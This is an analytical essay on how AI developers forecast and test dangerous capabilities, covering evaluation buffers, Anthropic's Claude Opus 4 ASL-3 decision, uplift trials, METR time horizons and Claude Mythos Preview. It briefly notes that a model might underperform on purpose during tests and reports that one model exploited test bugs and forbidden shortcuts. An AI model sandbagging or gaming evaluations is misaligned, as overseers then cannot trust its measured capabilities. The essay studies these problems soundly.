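The buffer had to be larger than the interval between tests. Suppose models become dangerous at 600 units of effective compute, so the alarm should go off at 100. A model with 99 units passes, but by the next scheduled test its successor has 396 and sets off the alarm. The company then has to finish testing and install safeguards before effective compute reaches 600, which is only about 1.5 times higher.

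Setting the alarm at the right level requires predicting from today's model what one with six times the effective compute could do. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer, because "our current techniques aren't capable of giving confident buffer predictions". It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. It considered the danger minimal while capabilities were improving smoothly, but thought it might need quantitative predictions later.

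The same review found that one round of tests finished three days late and that some tests did not use basic elicitation methods such as chain-of-thought prompting. Anthropic lengthened the interval from three months to six so testers would not have to rush. That probably made each test better, but it also doubled the time in which a model could improve unnoticed. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy around published safety goals and reports on the risk from all its deployed models.

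A sixfold buffer is also smaller than some gains from post-training, such as the roughly ninefold gain that Epoch AI estimated for o1 on science questions. o1's extra training added few operations, so a developer that counted operations would have seen no reason to test again. Measuring effective compute by performance would have revealed the jump, but only once the developer had the improved model.

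METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies somewhat behind the leaders, requires both testing at set intervals and an explicit forecast. Once its models are no longer clearly behind the frontier, the company tests them after every fourfold increase in effective compute and at least every six months. Before each round of scaling, it must also write a safety case, using test results, scaling laws and records of the model's behaviour. It must stop scaling unless a third party approves the safety case and the case shows that the next model will not cross a dangerous threshold before the company has the necessary safeguards.

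This avoids much of the Chamber of Commerce's catch-22, because the developer starts from a model it has already tested and only has to show that a limited step beyond it is safe. Forecasts over such small steps can be good, as Apple's researchers showed for ordinary benchmarks, but a safety case would be much weaker if the next model used a new kind of post-training.

### How long an interval lasts in 2026

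How long a fourfold increase takes depends on how fast effective compute grows. Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms increase it about sixfold a year. If we assume, for example, that a company's training compute also grows fourfold a year, its effective compute grows 24-fold a year. The last column shows how long a sixfold buffer would last at that rate.

| Pace | Time to a fourfold increase | Time left in the buffer |
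|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms only (6-fold a year) | 9 months | 12 weeks |
| Better algorithms and more compute (24-fold a year) | 5 months | 7 weeks |
| Seven times faster than the second row | 3 weeks | 1 week |

The third row assumes that the growth of effective compute, on a logarithmic scale, has sped up by as much as the recent fall in OpenAI's loss on its own code. At that pace, a three-month training run would contain about four intervals, so the company would have to test the model during training. It would then have a week to respond to an alarm, but a test with human volunteers can take two weeks.

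The third row is probably too pessimistic about capabilities overall. Loss on one company's code can fall quickly because the company has found better training data for code, and METR saw no matching acceleration in the capability index. The second row is a more reasonable guide, but it still leaves little time to build safeguards from scratch after an alarm.

Intervals measured in months have a similar problem. Testing every six months seemed cautious in 2024, but capabilities can now change a great deal between tests. At the AI Security Institute's estimated rate for a small token budget, the length of cyber task that models can complete grows 1.6-fold in three months and 2.4-fold in six, so a company that measured two hours at one test could find nearly five hours six months later. With a larger token budget, the institute found a steeper trend, which would mean roughly fourfold growth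 in six months.

### Proposals for stricter assessment

The strictest proposal came from Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who writes as TurnTrout. In 2023 he suggested requiring developers to predict their model's outputs in detail. A government would supply a few hundred varied prompts, such as "In the year 2042, humans finally". Without running the model, the developers would have to predict the probability it gave to each likely next token. They could use other AIs to help only if they could predict those AIs equally well. They would pass if their average error was below a fixed limit, and each attempt would use new prompts.

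This is far harder than forecasting a model's loss. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's average performance on a body of code without knowing what the model would do with any particular line. Turner thought that anybody who could predict individual outputs would probably understand the model well, and that the rule would give companies a commercial reason to seek that understanding. He admitted that predicting the outputs of even a two-layer model with 6.3 million parameters would probably take serious effort, and that the requirement could stop all new frontier models for a long time.

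The developers' predictions also have to be checked against a model's actual outputs, so they can't take the test before training begins. Turner suggested applying it at regular checkpoints, with training continuing only if the developers passed. Passing would show that they understood the current checkpoint, which is some evidence about the next one but doesn't rule out a sudden new ability. He soon stopped thinking that passing the test was enough to justify releasing a powerful model. He has since withdrawn the proposal because he no longer believes that pretraining a large enough language model is inherently dangerous. The test is clearly too difficult at present, but that wasn't his reason for withdrawing it.

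Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed principles for legislation that are closer to existing practice. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises them as risk assessment requirements, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside companies with employee-like access, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing the frontier. Amodei wants a federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and wants companies to remain liable for harm they carelessly cause even if they have obeyed that law. Anthropic similarly argues that Congress should override state laws only if it enacts a rigorous federal system, and then only within narrow limits.

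How much warning such a law would give depends on when its duties apply. If a risk assessment was due before training, a company would need a forecast to write it, but if it was due before release, the company could rely mostly on tests. The evaluators inside companies might add the most warning, because auditors who arrive after training can only test what the company has already built. With an employee's access, evaluators could read the plan for a run, see the results from small models, examine unfinished copies of the model and challenge the company's forecast while there was still time to change the run.

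## Claude Opus 4: why a dangerous capability is easier to find than to exclude

The original version of SB 1047 would have made developers take extra precautions with a model they had not yet trained unless they could show that it would not be dangerous. Anthropic's own policy applied a similar rule to finished models. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 with new safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It had not established that the model was capable enough to need them, but it could no longer rule that out.

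### The decision

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It released every model before Claude Opus 4 at ASL-2, which includes training models to refuse dangerous requests and defending the weights against opportunistic theft. ASL-3 is for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic says this level adds programs that monitor conversations and block a narrow range of dangerous material, as well as more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights.

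Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect eight days before the release, required the company to make a case that a model was far enough below each threshold. The case had to cover the most likely routes to harm, include tests of the model without its safety training, and allow for the resources of a realistic attacker. If Anthropic couldn't make the case, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". In a footnote, the company anticipated that it might spend a long time unable to rule out a danger it had no proof of.

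According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the new models, the company could confidently rule out ASL-4, which concerns substantial help to a state weapons programme, but not ASL-3. Anthropic might still remove the new safeguards if further tests were reassuring.

When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7, the model before Opus 4, it acknowledged a "very real possibility" that models in the near future would need ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company then began preparing them. The warning was useful because the safeguards were ready when Opus 4 was. But Anthropic gave no probability, and nobody could check whether the warning was correct, because Anthropic released Opus 4 without knowing whether the model had crossed the threshold.

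### The trial with human participants

The most direct evidence came from an uplift trial, an experiment that compares people who have a model with people who don't. Groups of 8 to 10 participants, hired through two outside companies, had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources. The other groups also had a version of Claude that had no safeguards and could think at length and do online research. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of the steps involved.

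| Participants had | Average score | Ratio to control group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | 1 |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Anthropic released Sonnet 4, a smaller advance, at the same time and kept it at ASL-2. In an earlier round, Sonnet 3.7 had a ratio of 1.53.

Anthropic had decided that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's ratio was below 2.8, but too close to it for Anthropic to rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. This caution was sensible because the groups were so small. If the control group's true average had been 22% instead of 25%, the ratio would have been almost 2.9.

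The trial could not have produced the ratio set for the upper level. The control group scored 25%, so even perfect plans from everyone who used Claude would have given a ratio of only 4. Anthropic also set an alternative mark, a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means the difference between the groups' scores, it was also out of reach, because the Claude group would have had to score 105%. A low ratio could have reassured Anthropic, but hardly any result could have shown that the threshold had been crossed.

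The participants also only wrote plans, and every plan contained at least one critical failure. Real attackers would need materials, persistence and practical laboratory skill, and Anthropic was unsure how much these requirements limit what a novice can do.

### Tests that disagreed

Other tests gave mixed results. In two long virology exercises, the model had to design a workflow and write laboratory protocols. Anthropic treated a score below 50% as ruling out the threshold and one above 80% as ruling it in, while scores in between called for more testing. With five attempts at each exercise, Opus 4 scored 83% on one and 72% on the other. Biosecurity specialists from Deloitte, who questioned the model over three days, found that it substantially increased the risk in parts of the process but also made critical errors that would have stopped many people from succeeding.

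Opus 4 beat human experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, while the two previous models Anthropic compared it with each beat them on 18. The level for concern was 27. In an exercise on evading the checks DNA suppliers run on orders, Opus 4 passed some steps but never completed the whole task.

Anthropic's policy required proof of safety, so these results led it to decide against releasing Opus 4 with ordinary safeguards. If it had instead needed proof of danger before acting, the same results would probably have justified ordinary safeguards.

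### OpenAI's decision two months later

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company treated it as "High" in biology and chemistry, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, although it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could do so. One OpenAI employee thought releasing the model without safeguards against such harm would have been "deeply irresponsible" (Fortune, 2025).

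OpenAI relied more on the trend than Anthropic did. Its earlier models had already been close to the "High" level, and it reasoned that several small improvements could together bring a model to that level. Suppose each new model is 3 points better than the last, and a test can reliably detect only differences of 5 points or more. A developer that compares each model only with its immediate predecessor could miss every improvement, even though the fifth new model is 15 points better than the starting point. Anthropic had the same worry about a set of biology questions on which Opus 4 did about as well as Sonnet 3.7, and considered the result only weak reassurance.

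The test results for ChatGPT agent were mixed as well. It scored below the typical PhD scientist at fixing faulty laboratory protocols. On ten questions that required extensive searches of the scientific literature, it answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. Seven outside experts thought it could greatly help people with some laboratory experience, but it gave wrong details that could set even a semi-experienced person back by months.

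*Risky Business*, by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praises OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence. OpenAI then gave GPT-5 the same "High" rating in biology and chemistry for the same reason. A year later, in August 2026, it was still treating its newest models as "High" in both fields.

### What a run of failures can show

One success shows that a model can do a task, but a model that fails might still succeed with different prompts or tools, or a larger budget.

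More failures are stronger evidence, but the evidence accumulates slowly. If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest success rate that the failures leave plausible at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works well when n is more than about 30. If all 300 of 300 runs fail, p is about 1%. The true rate could be zero, but if it is 1%, someone who makes 1,000 attempts will almost certainly succeed at least once.

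| Failures in a row | Highest plausible success rate | Chance of a success in 1,000 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | over 99.99% |
| 300 | 1% | over 99.99% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 60,000 | 0.005% | 5% |

To bring the last figure down to 5%, testers need to observe about 60 failures for every attempt a user might make. They can collect that many with short, computer-graded questions, but not with two-day trials of human volunteers. Even if all ten people in a group like those in Anthropic's trial had critical failures, the result would be compatible with a success rate of up to 26%.

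Repeated attempts are most useful to an attacker who can recognise success. Opus 4 averaged 0.45 on the biology questions where it roughly matched Sonnet 3.7, but taking the best of 30 attempts at each question raised its score to 0.81. Anthropic relied on the average because an attacker could not tell which answers were right. The table is therefore a better guide to cyberattacks, where success is usually obvious, than to biology.

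The calculation also assumes that users will make the same kind of attempts as the testers. Suppose all 300 runs use one scaffold, and another scaffold that nobody has tried would succeed half the time. Testers could not learn this from the 300 failures, or from three million more runs with the first scaffold. The gains from reasoning training and larger token budgets show that an untried method can make a big difference. A model might also underperform on purpose during a test, in which case its failures would be poor evidence of what it can do.

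High scores can also mislead. Anthropic found that models could get very high scores on some computational biology tasks by looking up or remembering published results, although the tasks were meant to test original analysis. OpenAI had a similar problem with a model that could search the web for the answers. More importantly, nobody can ethically ask volunteers to make a real biological weapon, so even a perfect score only shows success at a substitute for the dangerous task. Neither company could therefore prove that its model was over the threshold, even though finding a capability is easier in principle than excluding one.

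### Using easier tasks to rule out harder ones

A model's failure at a task is more informative if the task is easier than the one that matters. If every model able to do the dangerous task could also do the easier one, a model that fails the easier one can't do the dangerous one. Karnofsky reasoned this way about exam questions on pathogens, and Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* describes how AI companies had relied on the same argument to justify releasing their models.

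Under its policy for automated AI research, Anthropic would consider a model unable to automate research as long as it could not do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Opus 4 solved an average of 16.6 of 42 hard software problems, short of the 21 that would have raised concern. But on another task, removing near-duplicate lines from a large file, it succeeded in 15 of 46 attempts, or 33%, above the 20% limit. Anthropic concluded that this task could no longer be used to rule anything out.

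This method stops being reassuring once models can do the easy task. On a set of virology questions with images, human experts averaged 22.1%, and Sonnet 3.7 beat that score before Anthropic tested Opus 4. According to Transformer, models matched people on the GPQA science questions within a year of the questions' release in 2023. Developers can replace an easy test with a harder one, but each replacement is closer to the dangerous task, so there is less margin between passing the test and being able to do that task. The argument may also fail for a model with uneven skills, which might do a hard task well but fail a supposedly easier one.

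Before Opus 4 came out, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris predicted in Transformer that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". His prediction came true for the ASL-3 threshold within months, though Anthropic could still make such an argument for ASL-4.

### Stronger elicitation, with a margin

Testers can also bring each attempt closer to the best a capable attacker could manage. Anthropic's policy called for scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting, plus a safety margin in case someone stole the model and improved it over the following months. The company admitted that this margin was very hard to estimate. For Opus 4, it tested several snapshots from different points in training and gave decision-makers the highest score from any snapshot in each area. This guards against relying on an unrepresentative snapshot, but it doesn't help if all the snapshots share a weakness.

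Some of the 2025 tests show how easily a model can look weaker than it is. The Sonnet 4 group in the uplift trial used an early snapshot that was probably less capable than the released model, so the group's ratio of 1.70 may be too low. ChatGPT agent apparently changed while the research group SecureBio was testing it. It began answering some questions after about 15 seconds of thought, without its usual long searches, and scored below o3 on them. Those scores alone would have suggested that the new system was less capable than the old one. OpenAI therefore describes its test results as a lower bound.

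Anthropic's middle zone in the virology exercises guarded against weak elicitation, since a score of 72% led to caution even though it fell below the 80% threshold.

### Forecasting behaviour too rare to see in a test

A pass-or-fail test throws away information. Two prompts may both fail when tried once, although one would work in 1% of attempts and the other in one attempt in a billion. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this difference to predict failures that have not happened yet. They estimate how likely each test prompt is to produce a harmful answer, then fit a curve to the ten highest probabilities:

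−ln Q(n) = A·n^(−k)

Q(n) is the probability with which a developer should expect the most effective of n prompts to work, and A and k are fitted numbers. The formula has the same form as the one OpenAI used to forecast GPT-4's HumanEval score, with the number of prompts in place of training compute. As an invented example, suppose the most effective of 100 prompts works once in 1,000 attempts and the most effective of 1,000 works once in 100. The formula then predicts that the most effective of 100,000 will work about 13% of the time. The developer would have good reason to strengthen its safeguards even if it had seen no harmful answers.

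Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for information about 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. They used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. A forecast of 1% could therefore mean anything from 0.1% to 10%, which may still be enough to decide whether a problem needs attention. Across a broader range of settings, they underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts.

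In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers repeatedly sampled a model's answers and checked them for useful instructions. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether any prompt would produce such instructions more than half the time.

The method assumes that future prompts will come from the same population as the test prompts, but real attackers adapt to what works, which Jones and colleagues did not test. Their largest simulated release was also far smaller than the billions of requests that popular models receive every day. And they could recognise a harmful answer because they already knew what it would contain. The method is best suited to predicting how often a model will reveal dangerous information it is known to have. For Opus 4, the harder question was whether all its help together would be enough for a novice, and nobody had reference answers for judging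 that.

### How late a developer might notice

Weak tests can delay the discovery of a dangerous capability even if they don't prevent it. Suppose a company's models gain 2 points of capability a month and its tests always read 6 points too low. Its models will be over a threshold for three months before any test could detect it. If the company tests every six months, the next test could be up to six months after that, and analysing the results takes another month. The company could therefore learn of the crossing up to ten months late, when its models are 20 points past the threshold.

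If capabilities grow twice as fast, the longest delay falls to eight and a half months, but by then the models are 34 points past the threshold. Competition can make this worse if it leads companies to test less often or less thoroughly.

Acting when a model is no longer clearly below the threshold can remove much of the delay. If the company in this example adds safeguards whenever a test comes within 20 points of the threshold, the safeguards arrive just in time at the slower pace and up to three and a half months late at the faster one.

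### From fixed tests to arguments

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, specified in advance which tests would decide whether a model had reached a threshold. The company dropped this approach in October 2024. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), predefined tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and the best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. The company would instead make a case from whatever evidence it had, as it did for Opus 4.

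Showing that a model was below a dangerous threshold kept getting harder. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating research, but wrote that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model so as not to rely on that judgement alone.

Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote the policy. The new version still describes dangerous capabilities in words, and Anthropic promised to keep its ASL-3 safeguards for chemical and biological weapons. But it stopped listing specific safeguards for future levels, an approach it now considered "overly rigid", and recommended that developers make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July, keeps this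 change. Anthropic writes there that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold.

The threshold descriptions can change too. In February, the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons covered models that could significantly help groups such as expert-backed teams, with possible damage far beyond that of COVID-19. By July, it covered models that could replace one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists, with possible damage comparable to COVID-19 or worse. The later wording is more specific about the kind of help that matters and includes less extreme disasters. A February forecast of when a model would cross the threshold would therefore have been about a different threshold from the one in place by July.

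### Objections to both approaches

Some people think the companies were too cautious. Boaz Barak, quoted in *GPT Agent Is Standing By*, acknowledged the objection that models only provide information people could find by searching. Anthropic's trial is some evidence against this, since the control group could search the internet and scored 38 points lower than the group with Opus 4. But the trial measured written plans, and the objection may be stronger for the practical work of making a weapon. Extra safeguards also sometimes block legitimate scientific questions.

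A high-risk rating given because developers "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability can also become permanent. As models pass the easier tests, developers can no longer show that a model is below the threshold, so every later model gets the same rating. OpenAI's "High" label may still be right in 2026, but it no longer shows which of the company's new models are more dangerous.

Other critics object that companies make these decisions themselves. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum around the time of the Opus 4 release, points out that such policies are voluntary. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, argue that independent bodies should help set thresholds, with safety margins, and that the response to a model near an intolerable threshold must include refusing to release it. They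 also cite Google's report that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the company's early-warning level for cyberattacks and that a revised model might reach the full threshold within months. Google set that threshold itself and would also decide whether a model had crossed it.

The 2026 rewrite drew different complaints. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi argues that Anthropic broke promises on which people had based important decisions. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund are concerned that the company dropped its commitment to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. They also give Anthropic's defence that the old thresholds gave it a reason not to declare them crossed, because doing so could require very costly safeguards or even a pause. They are cautiously favourable overall, since they prefer an honest policy to commitments that a company won't keep.

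The Opus 4 decision avoided that conflict because the safeguards were ready and Anthropic could release the model anyway. Admitting uncertainty would have been much harder if the next step had been a pause. The new policy removes some of the pressure to deny that a model is dangerous, but it also makes the company's judgement harder to check, since people may reasonably disagree about whether an argument is strong, whereas anyone can see whether a model scored above 80% on a fixed test. Anthropic concedes this and would like outside bodies to judge such arguments across the industry. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, still make the final decision about its own models.

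## Claude Mythos Preview: a model that outran the trend

One of OpenAI's reasons for putting extra safeguards on ChatGPT agent was that its models had been improving steadily, so another small gain could bring one to the "High" level. This reasoning relies on the simplest way to forecast the next AI system, which is to draw a line through the scores of earlier ones and extend it. Anyone can do this with published scores and release dates, whereas OpenAI's forecasts of GPT-4 needed small models that only OpenAI could train. Most models have landed fairly close to such lines, but Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in the spring of 2026, did not.

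### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known trend line is METR's, which tracks the length of tasks that AI models can complete. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and compared those times with AI models' success on the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon measures task difficulty, so a model with a two-hour horizon might need only ten minutes for a task that takes a person two hours.

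METR finds the horizon by fitting a curve to the model's results on tasks of many lengths:

P = σ(β · log₂(h/t))

P is the chance that the model completes a task, t is the time a person needs for it, and h is the horizon, the value of t at which P is 50%. σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, and the fitted parameter β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. In August 2025, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*, LessWrong). Those figures imply a β of about 0.56, so GPT-5 would have completed a nine-hour task about a quarter of the time.

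Forecasters like this measure because it has no built-in maximum. An ordinary benchmark stops at 100%, but somebody can always write a longer task.

### What the trend implied for November 2026

In March 2025 METR reported that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released the month before, had a horizon of about an hour. When METR (2026) recalculated the trend in January with a revised set of tasks, the doubling time was still 196 days over the whole period, but 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the doubling time at 3.6 months, or about 110 days, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They measured horizons of up to 27 hours for public models.

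The table extends METR's three earlier rates to 20 November 2026 from two starting points.

| Doubling time | From Claude 3.7 Sonnet (1 hour, February 2025) | From Claude Opus 4.5 (5.3 hours, November 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 9 hours | 19 hours |
| 131 days | 29 hours | 36 hours |
| 89 days | 140 hours | 89 hours |

Someone who extended the published trend in March 2025 would have predicted a third of what METR measured. The 131-day line from the same starting point is only two hours off, but METR calculated that rate in January 2026, so the agreement is partly hindsight. The fastest line is far too high from either starting point.

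One reason may be that multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. GPT-4o had a horizon of about 6 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released nine months later, had one of about an hour. Much of that gain was within the 2-to-30-minute range, so a trend fitted to those models would tend to be too steep for later ones.

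The tasks also changed between measurements. In January METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. GPT-5's measured horizon rose by 55% and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, although neither model had changed. For models released since 2023, the old tasks gave a doubling time of 165 days and the new ones 131. Over the 21 months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that difference alone doubles the forecast horizon, from 14 hours to 29.

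By November METR had changed the tasks again, this time to harder ones. A rise from one hour to 27 in 21 months means a doubling every 4.4 months, slower than the 3.6 months that METR reported. Both figures could be right if the harder tasks also lower the horizons of older models.

In January, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. Human times in the November set are also mostly estimates, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much this uncertainty matters. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. A 27-hour horizon could therefore be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The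 original 9-hour forecast is still below that range, but the 131-day forecasts from both starting points fall well within it.

Cheating can also make the measurement less reliable. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June and found that it exploited bugs in the tests or used forbidden shortcuts more often than any public model METR had run in the same setup. The model's horizon depended heavily on how METR counted those attempts, so it is hard to judge whether a forecast of such a model's horizon was right.

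Even an accurate horizon may not apply to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations from METR's trend with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. According to Faisal, the companies' figures were about 16 and 9 minutes, respectively. METR's tasks mostly have answers that a program can check, whereas employees give models messier work. Faisal reports that when METR asked models to design evaluations for its own research, none of the results was good enough to use, though the best model was "borderline above the bar".

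### Forecasts that people put on record

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, published a forecast on 14 January 2026 that anyone can score. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives her median for the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year as 24 hours. She put a 20% chance on less than about 15 hours and 20% on more than about 40.

Three weeks later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, with a horizon of about 12 hours. By March Cotra thought her January forecast was much too low, and guessed that the figure at the end of the year would be over 100 hours if METR could still measure it. She also had other reasons to raise her forecast, including AI agents that had written a C compiler, a task that would take a person weeks or months. Her January median is much closer to November's 27 hours than her March guess is, though the comparison is a little unfair to the March guess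 because it was about tasks like those in METR's older set.

The measurement that prompted the revision was very uncertain. METR's 95% range for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours. Extending the 131-day trend from Opus 4.5 gives about 8 hours, well inside that range, so the results could not show whether Opus 4.6 was above the trend or on it. METR was running out of hard tasks. Opus 4.6 solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 software tasks that METR thought would take people more than eight hours.

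Cotra also doubts that horizons will mean much once they reach several weeks, because people nearly always split projects of that length into smaller pieces. If a team of AI agents could do the same, agents that reliably complete 80-hour tasks might keep making progress on projects of any size. She expects this to work only partly, but if she is right, horizons could keep doubling at a steady pace while what the agents can do together changes abruptly.

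*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) extended the trend in models' ratings from head-to-head comparisons by users, then converted the ratings into scores on benchmarks for agents. One benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, which tests agents on fixing real bugs in software projects. The paper predicted that at the start of 2026 the best agents would solve 87% of the problems and agents with little elicitation would solve 54%. The actual figures were about 81% for the best agents and more than 70% for agents with very simple scaffolding. The forecast for the best agents was close, but anyone who had relied on the low-elicitation forecast would have badly underestimated what a casual user could do.

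Some forecasts from 2025 were too high. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress published that April, put the top score on SWE-bench Verified at 85% by the end of August. The best score by then was about 75%, as a commenter on tdo's post pointed out. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had earlier seen reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress, which might have meant a horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5 reached barely more than a quarter of that. He saw no very large jumps, although companies had greatly increased reinforcement learning and trained several models much larger than GPT-4.

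### When the line bends

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined whether progress had really sped up by fitting eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability. The curves ranged from a straight line to one that rises to infinity on a particular date. To test each curve, Epoch fitted it to only the earlier results, predicted the next six months, then moved the cut-off forward and repeated this. This is a fairer test than checking how closely a curve fits past results.

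Three of the measures had accelerated: Epoch's own capability index, METR's time horizon and a combined score for mathematics. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others, predicted these measures best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems on which models get five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch suggests companies had not aimed their reinforcement learning at that kind of work, but Epoch had only about a year of earlier results to compare.

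In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024. In the index's published scores, a line from GPT-3.5 in March 2022 to Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best model listed for May 2024, rises by about 6 points a year. A forecaster extending that line would have predicted a best score of 136 in December 2024. OpenAI's o1 scored 142 that month, about a year earlier than the line would have reached that score.

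The two lines together predict well now, but nobody could have fitted the second one in the summer of 2024, because there were no reasoning models yet. Trend forecasting worked again once a few had come out, but it was least useful for the first reasoning model. That is a problem if the system that crosses the critical threshold is also the first of a new kind.

### The step to Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, two months after releasing Opus 4.6. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, puts the difference at several ordinary release cycles. The gain in hacking ability worried people most. Mythos Preview could find unknown flaws in widely used software and write programs to exploit them, often with little human help. Anthropic wrote that it had not specifically trained the model to do this, and that the skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning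 and working autonomously.

Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave selected organisations access so they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable model. Parekh (2026) calls this restricted access a velvet rope in his newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*.

Anthropic therefore knew about the skill before any general release, when it could still choose who would use the model. That was a success for testing. But for a system that might cause irreversible harm, the discovery would have been late, because restricting release doesn't prevent someone from stealing the weights or stop the model from acting on its own inside the company.

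Even a trend line that perfectly predicted the model's average performance would have been a poor guide to its hacking ability. Hacks usually take many steps, so a small gain in reliability at each step can bring a large gain in success. Anthropic also had less reason to watch for a leap in hacking than in, say, programming, because it hadn't set out to train the model to hack. A developer can avoid this problem by forecasting each dangerous ability separately, but only for the abilities it has thought to include.

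It isn't clear whether Mythos Preview was a one-off leap or the start of a steeper trend. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which covers events up to 15 July, supports the first interpretation. According to Mowshowitz, it describes a later model, Model 2, which Anthropic uses only internally. Anthropic considers Model 2 "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", another model in the Mythos line, and reports no jump like the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. On Anthropic's internal capability index, Model 2 is 1.5 points ahead, which Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress.

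He suspects that the index understates the model's capabilities. On a test of whether models could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8%. A forecaster watching only the index would have seen an ordinary step and missed the large one in research ability.

Other evidence favours a steeper trend. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If that is right, Mythos Preview exceeded the old trend partly because progress had already sped up, and forecasters who treat the model as a fluke will underestimate its successors.

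### Models that landed on the line or below it

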